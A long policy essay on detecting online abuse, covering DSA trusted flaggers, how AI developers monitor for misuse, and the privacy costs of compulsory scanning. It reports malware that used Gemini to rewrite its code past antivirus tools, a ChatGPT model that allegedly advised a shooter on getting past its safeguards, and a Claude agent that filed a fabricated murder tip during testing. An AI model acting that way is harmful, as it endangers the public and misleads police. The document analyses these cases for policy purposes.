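Removal rates can't establish whether accreditation works, because they don't measure what the platform would have done with the same notice from somebody else. Many flaggers were already reporting material before they were accredited, some through voluntary schemes such as Meta's Trusted Partner Programme, which Radel-Cormann notes is open to organisations with expertise in any policy area. Platforms also search for material themselves and might have found some of the same posts soon afterwards.

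Comparing a trusted flagger's removal rate with an ordinary user's doesn't isolate the effect of accreditation, because they may report different kinds of content. TikTok removed 46% of the posts HateAid reported in 2025, and X removed 74% over two years. HateAid sent most of these test reports before it was accredited. For e-Enfance, which was accredited, the rates were 83% on TikTok and 23% on X. Accreditation is a much less likely explanation for e-Enfance's higher rate on TikTok and lower rate on X than the content reported, which was mainly hate speech and insults for HateAid and the harassment of minors for e-Enfance.

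Flaggers also choose what to report. An anti-piracy firm with a clear copyright claim should have a higher success rate than a charity that has to explain why a humiliating post is illegal, even if a platform treats both equally.

To separate these effects, a flagger could report a few hundred similar scam ads, half through the priority channel and half as an ordinary user, and compare the results, much as the University of Michigan researchers did with copyright and nudity reports on X. It would be wrong to do this with real victims' images, because half the victims would wait longer for help, but scam ads are plentiful and a flagger can't report them all at once anyway.

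Hungary's hotline received over 50% more reports in 2025, its first full year as a trusted flagger. NMHH writes that the status helped platforms handle its notices more effectively, but the increase in reports shows only that more people contacted the hotline.

### Funding and workload

Sekwenz and colleagues give the most detailed account of the work. In October 2025 they emailed the 46 bodies then on the Commission's list. Seven agreed to take part, including the flagger that spent over 200 hours on its application, and eight people from them gave interviews of about an hour. Seven people from five of the organisations then joined a 90-minute online workshop, partly because several interviewees had asked to meet other flaggers.

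The sample is small, about 15% of the flaggers at the time, and the researchers sent only one invitation, so bodies with complaints may have been more likely to reply. Many of those interviewed had only recently received the status, and the study includes no interviews with platforms or regulators, who might have disputed the flaggers' accounts. Still, the last two interviews produced no new themes, and nobody at the workshop disagreed with the main findings, so the complaints are probably common, at least among flaggers of this kind.

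None of the interviewees described dedicated funding for the role. At one organisation the work fell to "whoever has time". Another representative listed the steps for a single case: find the violation, save the evidence, write the report, split it into as many as 60 parts, submit them, record each confirmation email in a spreadsheet, and check later whether the post is gone. Several flaggers use software, in some cases with AI, to search for suspicious content, but people still have to review what it finds.

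Platforms add to flaggers' work by limiting how much they can submit at once. One platform accepted at most 10 links at a time, through a page that expired after an hour. An interviewee who used to email whole lists said Meta accepted 20. Debunk.org's reports to Meta covered an average of 18 pages each, so the number of reports it files may depend as much on Meta's form as on the number of scams. The German federation vzbv has also met a ten-entry limit, which it finds especially frustrating when scammers create ads automatically.

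e-Enfance spends 60 to 75 minutes on an average report. At that rate, its 4,150 removal requests in 2025 would have taken between 4,150 and about 5,200 hours, or around three full-time jobs, before anyone answered a phone call from a child. The cost probably deters applicants. One of the interviewees knew of organisations that hadn't applied because there was no compensation, and BIPT's *Annual Activity Report on the application of the Digital Services Act* shows that the Belgian regulator received only four applications in 2025. It approved three and was still examining the fourth at the end of the year.

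Both French organisations want a dedicated fund. e-Enfance proposes that the largest platforms and search engines pay for it, and that each flagger's share depend on its staff, its technical costs, and the quality and number of its reports. Paying by the number of reports would reward flaggers for reporting doubtful posts, so a fixed grant with a check on accuracy would be safer.

In the same study, researchers showed interviewees the figures for trusted flaggers in the DSA's Transparency Database, and several didn't recognise their own work. One had sent dozens of reports and thought perhaps fewer than ten appeared. Platforms may record a removal as a breach of their own rules, even when the flagger reported a crime. Extra links that flaggers paste into a free-text box to get around the link limit may also go unrecorded. Until the Commission fixes the database, outsiders can't use it to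 check what flaggers claim in their own reports.

Delay is also hard to measure. Flaggers at the workshop disagreed about whether to measure it from when they send a notice or from when the platform confirms receipt, and some platforms never confirm receipt.

### Are flaggers censors?

Critics in Germany have called trusted flaggers an "opinion police". According to heise online, REspect!, the country's first trusted flagger, has faced hatred and defamation, and the United States has imposed sanctions on two HateAid activists.

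The platforms' refusals are the best evidence against the charge. The nine services for which e-Enfance gives full counts removed about 67% of what it reported, and only 48% if TikTok is excluded, so they evidently don't treat its notices as orders. Interviewees in the study by Sekwenz and colleagues described similar refusals, including replies that a post the interviewees considered illegal didn't violate the platform's terms.

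A platform's decision to remove or keep a post doesn't prove whether the flagger was right, however. Meta rejected only three of Debunk.org's 1,468 reports, which would be an error rate of 0.2% if Meta's decisions were always correct, but nobody outside the two organisations has checked those decisions. One interviewee complained that platforms had removed some large accounts three times and then restored them. The interviewee saw this as abuse of the appeals system, but the account owners would presumably say that the flagger was wrong each time. Independent lawyers would have to review a random sample of removals to find out how often flaggers get lawful posts deleted, and none of these reports includes such a review.

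Suspensions would also indicate error, but there seems to be no public count of them. The European Commission's draft guidelines explain how regulators should suspend or revoke trusted flagger status. BIPT's report mentions no suspensions in Belgium, though the country's first trusted flagger had held the status for less than three months at the end of the year.

Some of the evidence supports the critics. Debunk.org says its main aim is to find pages that violate Meta's Community Standards, so at least one flagger seems to use the loophole that van de Kerkhof identified for reports under a company's own rules. This is harmless when the targets are fake doctors and fraudulent investments, which are usually illegal as well, but if a flagger did the same with lawful political speech, the public would have trouble finding out.

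The risk also depends on a flagger's subject. About a third of the bodies on the March list cover illegal speech, and five cover elections or civic debate. The others mostly deal with material such as scams, pirated films and child abuse, where mistakes are less likely to affect political argument. Jahangir says that none of the 90 flaggers accredited by November was a law enforcement body or an EU agency. Frontex could become the first, and its monitoring would also cover content related to disinformation, much of which is lawful. So the flaggers' record so far isn't evidence against the most serious version of the objection, which is about the state.

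### AI-generated material

The flaggers' published figures don't separate AI-made material from the rest. e-Enfance sorts harms into cyberbullying, intimate images, sexual extortion, identity theft and exposure to harmful content, and a fake nude could count under several of these headings. Point de Contact recorded a 250% increase in gender-based and sexual cyberviolence in 2025, but the published summary doesn't attribute any of the increase to AI.

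Debunk.org describes AI-made material but doesn't count it. For example, ads for an illegal gambling game called Chicken Road used deepfakes of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo and other public figures. The group identified the deepfakes through visual flaws, comparison with genuine footage and its own pattern-matching software. Visual flaws are becoming less reliable as evidence as generators improve, so a count based on them would probably be too low. Debunk.org can show that a scam ad's offer is fraudulent without knowing how someone made the video. But without a count, lawmakers can't tell from these reports how much of the flagged material would have been prevented by a safeguard in an image model.

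Flaggers also see only what somebody has published or sent to them. Of e-Enfance's 4,150 removal requests, 2,199 concerned private messaging services, where trusted flagger status doesn't apply. e-Enfance reports that some offenders approach a child on a public platform and then move to private messages, and that platforms have refused to act against the original account because the crime took place elsewhere. Some Instagram posts disappear before a flagger can save the evidence. In the classmate's case, a flagger would never learn of any other nudes that the student made but didn't share.

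Many flaggers depend on victims and bystanders to find the material. At one hotline in the interview study, 90% of reports came through its public form. This may be why Point de Contact, after its first year as a trusted flagger, wants hosts and internet providers to prioritize its notices too, and online services to start looking for intimate images themselves.

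## What model developers see, and what they have done about it

A trusted flagger sees only what people publish or send to it, but a company that runs a model receives every request its users make. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all search those requests for misuse, mostly without being legally required to. Their record is the best evidence on whether developers could meet a duty to detect.

### How developers monitor for misuse

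First, a classifier, software trained to sort text or images into categories, automatically scores the user's request, the model's answer or both. Above a certain score, the system can refuse the request, cut off the answer, or let the conversation continue and queue it for review. In the classmate's case, a classifier that examined the photo together with the instruction could prevent the nude image from being generated, without anyone at the company having to look at the photo or the instruction.

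Many requests are too ordinary to judge one at a time. Anyone might ask a chatbot to translate a job offer into Swahili. But if forty new accounts with the same payment details ask for the same job offer in six languages, they probably belong to scammers. Developers therefore employ analysts who compare accounts and follow up on outside tips.

Human reviewers read the most serious cases. They can warn the user, ban the account, alert another company or tell the police. Engineers can then use the case to improve the classifier.

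A developer sees much less when people use its model through another company's app. All the requests from the classmate's photo-editing app may arrive under the app maker's account, so the developer might not know whether forty attempts came from one student or from forty. It can cut off the app but not the student. Some business customers also have contracts under which the developer keeps no record of their requests, so analysts have nothing to compare.

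### Three cases from the threat reports

All three companies publish threat reports describing misuse they found and stopped. The abuse had gone much further in some cases than in others.

In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence group described PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that sent Google's Gemini model requests to rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus software would miss it. The group had identified the program in June, when it was apparently still in testing and could not yet break into a victim's network. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.

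In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding tool, Claude Code, and traced it to a group that it believes worked for the Chinese state. The group was trying to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had succeeded with a few. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the targets.

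The third case had gone much further. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and had threatened to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. After the thefts, Anthropic banned the accounts and built a new classifier for this kind of attack, which may protect other organisations in future.

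Hacking is a favourable test for monitoring because it takes many steps, often over days or weeks, and each step leaves a record. In the classmate's case, the student needed only one request, so a developer that missed it would have had no other chance to prevent the image.

### What the threat reports leave out

OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Like the number of CyberTipline reports, this total doesn't show how much abuse went undetected, so it could be most of the networks abusing OpenAI's models or a tiny fraction of them.

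| Company | What its 2025 threat reports mainly contain | What a reader can't work out from them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Case studies of scams, hacking and covert political influence, with a running total of networks | What share of such networks it finds |
| Anthropic | Long case studies of crime and espionage, some with the number of victims | How typical those cases are |
| Google | How known state-backed groups use Gemini, and malware that uses AI | How much misuse comes from people it wasn't already tracking |

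Google's approach is well suited to detecting misuse by state-backed hackers. Its January 2025 report looked at how groups its analysts already followed were using Gemini, and found that the model made them more productive but gave them no new kinds of attack. But a list of known state-backed hackers would not include a student misusing a classmate's photo or a teenager planning a shooting.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. The comparison is useful, but it depends on OpenAI recognising the scammers. If its software mistook fraudulent messages for ordinary emails, the ratio would look better than it is.

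Anthropic separately publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed. The number of successful appeals is a minimum count of wrongful bans, since many people with a good case never appeal.

Outsiders can't tell from any of this how quickly developers act. Developers could easily improve this by stating, for every case, how much time passed between the first request that broke the rules and their first response, and whether anyone had been harmed by then. This would still leave out the cases they missed, which tend to come to light only when a victim complains or when police or journalists examine an attacker's chats, though the best-known example began with a case that OpenAI had caught.

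### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. According to the police account in Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, she shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school before killing herself.

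Eight months earlier, in June 2025, she had sent ChatGPT messages about gun violence over several days, and OpenAI's automated system had flagged them. About a dozen employees debated whether the messages pointed to real violence. The company's leaders decided to ban the account but not to contact the police. *After Tumbler Ridge, the Carney government needs to lead on AI regulation* (2026), a newspaper column available through QOSHE, recounts that the Wall Street Journal revealed this debate ten days after the shooting.

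OpenAI has confirmed the ban. It says it did not tell the police because the account's activity showed no "credible or imminent planning" and so did not meet its threshold for a referral, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. mass shooting, minister says* (2026). Van Rootselaar got around the ban and kept using ChatGPT, according to rdnewsnow's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). A ban on its own can therefore make matters worse, because the company stops watching an account it was worried about and may not recognise the same person on a new one.

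Other claims about the case remain allegations. British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. The province alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. It relies on what whistleblowers told the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's public explanation is compatible with an internal disagreement but doesn't establish who recommended what.

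The contents of the chats are also partly in dispute. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI has refused to share them with the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Mother Jones published what it described as details of them in September. *Parliament to address AI safety* (The Canadian Press, 2026) summarises the most serious points: ChatGPT allegedly vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised Van Rootselaar on getting past its safeguards.

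If that is accurate, the model's answers were themselves a problem, regardless of what OpenAI did about the police. A court would also need to establish when those exchanges happened. If they came before the June ban, OpenAI's reviewers may have read them and still seen no credible plan. If they came after, the company failed to detect that a banned user had returned to the same subject.

A warning to the police might not have prevented the shooting. Officers had already been to the family's home several times over concerns about Van Rootselaar's mental health, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. Still, learning that she was describing gun violence to a chatbot would have given them a good reason to check again.

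### What changed afterwards

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met members of OpenAI's safety team on 24 February and said the next day that "of course a failure occurred here". He was disappointed that the company had brought no proposals, according to Unpublished's *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge* (2026). Osman (2026) reports in *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings* that ministers then threatened to legislate unless OpenAI changed how it alerts the police.

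Within days, OpenAI wrote to Solomon that it had made its criteria for referrals more flexible. It would no longer expect a user to have discussed a target, a method and a time before it told the police. It added that the new criteria would have led it to report the account it banned in June 2025. This means that OpenAI had enough information for a referral in June, but its rules at the time did not call for one.

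Altman apologised to the town in April. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI never delivered the reforms it promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). It would be easier to tell who is right if OpenAI published how many users it refers to the police and how many it considers referring but doesn't. Canada's AI Safety Institute gained access to the company's protocols in April and began a report on them, but the protocols show how staff should make decisions, and the failure in June was in a decision they actually made.

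Families of victims have also sued OpenAI over its failure to warn anyone. British Columbia is seeking damages to help pay for the recovery, including a replacement school and mental health care. It also wants a court order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Outside Tumbler Ridge, the order may matter more than the money, because it could subject OpenAI alone to something like a duty to report, without a new statute. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, told the Canadian Press that Bill C-34 would make such cases easier to argue by giving AI companies explicit legal responsibilities.

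### Anthropic's reports to the police

Anthropic, by contrast, contacted the police about several users in 2026, including some whom its staff did not consider dangerous. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which relays police records obtained by the San Francisco Standard, the company made at least nine reports to the city's police that year about threats to its staff and offices. Users made five of the threats in conversations with Claude or customer support. In all five cases, Anthropic gave officers identifying information, such as the user's name, phone number or billing address.

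On 29 July, for example, a user told Claude about a plan to bomb Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters that afternoon. Claude responded with a suicide helpline and the emergency number, and the company reported the threat the next day. The analyst who spoke to the police said he didn't find the threat credible because the time for the attack had already passed. In June, a man in Oklahoma who was angry about a refund wrote that he would come to the office with a pistol, and an employee did find that threat credible. The man says Anthropic was right to report him, and that it let him keep his account.

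In the best-known San Francisco case, a user told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought a semi-automatic rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company banned the account and told the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. A spokesperson described this as "our safeguards process working as intended". The man said he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had not arrested him.

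Anthropic refused to show officers the messages, citing an internal policy, Boguslaw writes in the American magazine The Prospect. A reasonable argument for this is that police can ask a judge for a warrant if they need a private conversation. But the refusal left officers trying to assess an identifiable man's threat without being able to read it.

In the Florida case, a woman allegedly told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had a new gun. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) draws on the arrest report, which gives a rare outside description of the monitoring. Anthropic's system detected the statements, which were severe enough to go to a human review team, and the team reported them. Deputies arrested the woman at home without incident, and court records show a felony charge on 30 September. The sheriff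 says she told investigators that she uses AI like a "diary".

In another case, Anthropic gave the FBI the messages and data of a user in South Korea who had threatened its headquarters. Police there visited him and found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026).

It is hard to say whether any of these reports prevented an attack. A police visit may have stopped someone serious or frightened someone who was venting. The woman in Florida had not been convicted when these accounts appeared, and her arraignment was set for November.

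Most of the known cases involved threats against Anthropic's own staff or premises. A company has a much stronger incentive to report threats against its own employees than to spend an analyst's time on threats against strangers. However, journalists found most of these cases by asking one police force for its records on the company, a search that would be expected to find threats against its San Francisco offices. The Florida case shows that Anthropic reports some threats against other people, though not how many.

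Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share personal data when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm. Brinsa complains that the company doesn't publish the threshold its reviewers apply, how fast they must act, or what happens to the conversations they decide not to report. So two leading developers have used quite different standards for the same decision, and users and potential victims could not have known either standard in advance. Anthropic's readiness to report may partly be a response to Tumbler Ridge, since every case described here came after it.

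### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic was also the source of a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, which made news in October 2026. One of its models sent the tip without a person doing so, and it was not a referral. According to the company's own report, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the tip on 18 July while "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of the pages had a police form for information about unsolved murders, and the model filled it in, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description near the scene.

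Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out sending forms. The tip went into the police department's spam folder and never reached a detective. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and informed the police on 7 October. The department called the delay unacceptable. Stan also reports that Claude models filed visa forms during tests, and that the White House now requires companies to disclose such incidents.

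Monitoring users would not have caught this, because there was no user. The incident is still relevant to referrals. In Florida, a team of people read the woman's messages before anyone called the sheriff, but a company that had to report thousands of threats might be tempted to let a model write and send the reports on its own. The Philadelphia tip shows how plausible a baseless report can look.

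### Detecting, judging and reporting

OpenAI detected the Tumbler Ridge messages in June 2025, so a law requiring it only to look for abuse would not have changed what happened next. Accounts differ on whether the failure was one of judgement or of reporting. On OpenAI's account, its staff applied too high a threshold, while on British Columbia's, the safety team judged the danger correctly but the leadership did not act on it.

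Those two failures need different rules. Poor judgement requires standards for assessing threats, such as trained reviewers, a written threshold and records that a regulator can inspect. If executives overruled a sound recommendation, the remedy is to require companies to report any serious threat their reviewers find, whether or not executives agree.

If such a duty covered only credible and imminent plans, it would set the same test that OpenAI says the account did not meet. Article 18 of the DSA seems broader, because it doesn't require an attack to be imminent. A broader duty would also lead to more police reports about jokes and diary entries.

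Van Rootselaar's return after the ban and the theft of data from 17 organisations are closer to failures to detect. But a duty to recognise returning users the company has banned for violent messages would be much narrower than a duty to monitor everyone, and easier to reconcile with a rule against general monitoring.

Developers can detect a threat and judge it well but still act too late. Anthropic reported one bomb threat the day after it was made, although the threat was for that same afternoon, and took more than three days to report the threat against Amodei. Phoenix Ikner asked some of his questions within minutes of the shooting at Florida State University. No review team could have read them, called the police and got officers to the campus in time. The developer's only useful tool against an attack like that is a safeguard that makes the model refuse or interrupt at once. In Van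 Rootselaar's case, by contrast, there were eight months in which to make a referral.

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits also raise the problem that Kraakman described with employers, because the strongest evidence against OpenAI is that its own system flagged the account. A duty to report threats without a duty to look for them would make that problem worse. Smaller chatbot companies, with less public attention and no threat analysts, may find it safer not to look for threats.

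## What compulsory monitoring costs in privacy and wrongful reports

Lawmakers could stop companies from avoiding evidence of abuse by requiring all of them to look for it. The main objection is that any developer, platform or accredited body with this duty has to check everyone to find a few dangerous people, and will wrongly suspect many others.

### Ten plans in 100 million conversations

Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, and in 10 of them the user is really planning violence. The company's detector catches 99% of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. (The figures are invented.) Each day it flags

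10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 real plans

99,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 harmless conversations

If each conversation comes from a different person, the company suspects about 100,000 people to find 10 with real plans. Only about one flag in 10,000 is right, because harmless conversations are far more common than real plans. For half the flags to be right, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 10 million harmless conversations.

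Human review helps a lot, but it is expensive. At five minutes per conversation, the company would need more than 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day of the year. If they recognised nine of the ten real plans and cleared 99% of the harmless conversations, the police would still receive about 1,000 wrong reports a day alongside the nine right ones. Strangers would also read 100,000 private conversations a day, many of them presumably about despair, anger or a crime novel.

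A company can set a higher threshold and flag fewer conversations. If the detector caught only half of the real plans but wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 100,000, it would produce about 1,000 false flags for five true ones. A few reviewers could handle that, but they would never see the other five plans. But someone who discusses an attack over several days, as Van Rootselaar did, gives the detector more than one chance to catch the plan.

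A much larger share of a detector's flags are correct when the abuse is common. If one request in 1,000 to a photo editor is an attempt to undress somebody, the same detector applied to a million requests would catch 990 attempts and wrongly flag 999 other requests. About half its flags would be right, and most of the wrong ones would lead to nothing worse than a refused edit. The objection is therefore strong against reporting suspected violence to the police, but fairly weak against a filter that blocks nudification.

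### Known images and new ones

Software that matches fingerprints of known abuse images makes far fewer mistakes, because it doesn't have to interpret anything. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) gives a false positive rate as low as 1 in 50 billion for some tools. Microsoft checked 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as CSAM. Checking that many items would produce less than one expected false match at a rate of 1 in 50 billion, compared with 9.6 million at 0.1%.

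The rates that companies report are higher because they measure the share of flags that turned out to be wrong. Human reviewers at Google rejected 18 of 1,576 fingerprint matches in 2023 (about 1.1%) and 10 of 1,834 in 2024 (about 0.5%). Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, looks for new abuse images and grooming, which have no fingerprints to match. Its moderators took no action on 20% of flagged cases in 2023 and 13% in 2024. Those results are much better than the hypothetical violence detector's, probably in part because grooming is more common on an app for teenagers than murder plots are in ordinary chats.

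The accuracy of even fingerprint matching depends on its settings, as Amazon's million false alarms showed. Judging a new image can also require information that isn't in the picture. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor, and his phone uploaded the pictures to Google. In 2022 the New York Times reported that Google had closed his account, alerted the authorities and refused to restore the account even after the police cleared him. A human reviewer may not prevent such a mistake, because the photo doesn't show why the father took it.

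### When a company searches for the state

Compulsory searches could also make convictions harder to obtain in the United States. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies, so if a company scans its users' files for its own reasons and reports what it finds, prosecutors can generally use the evidence. But a company that searches because the government requires it may count as the government's agent. The Supreme Court applied the amendment on this basis in Skinner (1989) to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules.

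In United States v. Ackerman (2016), AOL's filter matched one of four images attached to an email. AOL sent the email to NCMEC, and an analyst there opened it and all four attachments without a warrant. The Tenth Circuit, in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, held that NCMEC was a governmental entity or at least the government's agent, and that opening the email was a search. The ruling covered NCMEC's search, not AOL's filtering. Ackerman's conviction still stood because the courts later found that NCMEC had acted in good faith.

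In United States v. Rosenow (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that Yahoo and Facebook had not acted as government agents, partly because federal law required them to report abuse but not to search for it. That reason would no longer apply if the law required companies to detect abuse.

Courts also disagree about what police may do with a report. In United States v. Wilson (2021), the Ninth Circuit ruled that an officer needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had viewed. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had allowed officers to open such files without one. In 2024 the Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth that police needed a warrant, but it let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. Human review by the company is therefore useful legally as well as practically, although it intrudes further on users.

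A compelled search can be constitutional. The Supreme Court upheld the railway tests because their purpose was safety rather than ordinary policing. But in 2001 it ruled against a public hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine without their consent and shared the results with the police. A law that made companies search chats for crimes and report what they found would look more like the hospital's policy. Early prosecutions might still succeed, because courts can admit evidence that officers gathered in reasonable reliance on a statute before a court struck it down. The risk is also smaller for a safeguard that blocks a request and reports nobody, since it produces no evidence for a trial.

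### Scanning private messages in Europe

In the European Union, even voluntary scanning of private messages needs a legal exemption. Article 8 of the DSA bars governments from requiring general monitoring, while a separate privacy directive protects the confidentiality of messages from the companies that carry them. A temporary exemption from 2021 let those companies scan for CSAM and grooming. The European Parliament rejected an extension on 26 March 2026 by 311 votes to 228, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*, and the exemption lapsed on 3 April. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reports that Europol's director had grave concerns about losing the material from these scans.

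The exemption is now back and runs until 3 April 2028. Parliament accepted an amended version on 9 July, and the member states adopted it on 23 July, with Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining (Council of the European Union, *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26*, 2026).

The new regulation, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), requires nobody to scan. A company that chooses to must meet a long list of conditions:

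- It may not scan audio, or any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied".
- Software that scans text may look for patterns that suggest abuse but must not be able to work out what the messages are about.
- A person must confirm new material or suspected grooming before the company reports it.
- The company must delete the data within 12 months, give users a way to complain, and publish its error rates every year.

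France voted for the regulation but objected that the wording on encryption was very broad. The exemption covers only child sexual abuse, so it does not allow companies to scan private messages for fraud or threats. It also concerns messages between people. Conversations with a chatbot probably fall outside both the confidentiality rule and the exemption from it, so general data protection law would govern how OpenAI or Anthropic monitors European users.

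The EU has been negotiating a permanent law since 2022. The Commission's original proposal included compulsory detection orders that could reach encrypted messages, which critics called "chat control". Parliament and the member states have since rejected scanning encrypted messages but disagree about the rest. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, explains that the member states want to drop compulsory orders and make voluntary scanning permanent, partly because they fear narrower searches would find less. Parliament wants to keep compulsory orders but target them as precisely as possible. By late November its negotiators were insisting that searches be limited to individual users and known material, and that a judge approve them, according to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*.

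Compulsory monitoring can be milder than voluntary monitoring, contrary to the usual assumption. A compulsory search of one suspect's account intrudes on far fewer people than a voluntary scan of everybody's messages.

The two sides are due to meet on 8 December 2026, and an agreement is far from certain. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) reports that the talks had provisionally excluded encrypted content. But *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports a warning from Germany's bar association that Ireland, which is chairing the talks for the member states, has proposed removing the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The association thinks this could allow companies to check messages on a user's phone before encrypting them. Nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have signed an open letter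 against indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*.

### Lawful posts removed and questions not asked

Some evidence supports the fear of collateral censorship, though most of it comes from other kinds of content. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, examined a sample drawn from more than 108 million copyright removal requests, most of them generated by software. Nearly 30% of the sampled requests were of questionable validity, and about one in 25 targeted something that didn't match the copyrighted work. These were errors in requests, which platforms could in principle have rejected.

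In a 2024 study, The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, examined comments that had disappeared from Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of them were legal, depending on the country and platform. This doesn't show that legal duties caused the removals, since many of the comments may have broken the platforms' own rules, and page owners or commenters may have deleted some.

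The European Commission reports that Meta acted on 1.5 million items from EU users as CSAM in 2024. Users appealed roughly 76,900 of them, and Meta restored about 1,800, which is 2.3% of the appealed items and 0.12% of the total. The 0.12% counts only mistakes that a user challenged and Meta admitted, so the true error rate could be higher, and it cannot be calculated from either percentage.

People also change what they look up when they think somebody is watching. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Views fell abruptly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much the American government monitored the internet. Marthews and Tucker compared Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries before and after the same revelations, and found people searched less for terms they thought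 might get them into trouble with the US government.

Both studies concern secret surveillance by a government, which may frighten people more than a company's filter. A duty to report users to the police would make the filter more like government surveillance. There seems to be no comparable study of chatbots, although researchers could compare their use before and after the publicity about police referrals in 2026. Monitoring would do some good if it discouraged people from asking for help with an attack. But it could also lead a person with violent thoughts, who might have accepted a referral to a crisis line, to stop talking or switch to an open-weight model.

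### The case against monitoring chats

In an opinion piece for the Epoch Times, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, makes a civil liberties argument against Canada's Bill C-34. He argues that a chatbot company can find the conversations covered by Section 51 only by examining a vast number of lawful ones. Because penalties can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, the company has reason to send doubtful cases to the police. Officers could then receive private conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to see. Neilson expects users to avoid subjects such as terrorism, crime and mental health.

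Section 51 doesn't require the company to send the conversation to anyone, even if the "crisis intervention service" it mentions includes the police, as Neilson suggests it might. Some of this criticism therefore overstates the bill. The argument about incentives is stronger. Vague rules will push a company towards reporting, because reporting an innocent user risks a complaint, while staying silent before a shooting risks what happened to OpenAI.

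The best reply is that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already monitor these conversations and set their own thresholds for calling the police. Blocking a law like Bill C-34 would leave that monitoring and those thresholds in place. A good law could instead specify who may read a flagged conversation, how serious a threat must be before anyone reports it, how long the company may keep the records, and how a wrongly accused user can appeal.

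This is a persuasive case for regulating monitoring, but not for requiring it. The EU's exemption sets limits of this kind and leaves scanning optional. Users can now move to a service that monitors less, and compulsion would take that choice away. And once every company has to run scanning software, a legislature can fairly easily add new offences, as Congress did when it extended the CSAM reporting duty to trafficking and enticement.

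The limits also have to work in practice, and under the EU's earlier exemption they only partly did. The European Commission found that companies calculated their error rates in different ways, did not use the standard reporting form, and did not say whether they had used the least intrusive technology. It concluded that the data were "insufficient" to determine whether the exemption was proportionate, but saw no sign that it was disproportionate. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer objects that the Commission also failed to link the scanning to convictions. National figures don't settle whether the exemption was proportionate either. Danish police received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases, but several reports can concern one suspect, so the other 8,821 were not all mistakes.

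## Should one party carry the duty, or several?

If the law put the whole duty to detect abuse on one kind of company, everyone would know whom to hold responsible. A regulator could inspect one set of records, a victim could sue one defendant, and the company could not blame another company's filter. Fewer companies would have a reason to look through people's photos and messages. Economists would make a similar case for putting the duty only on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

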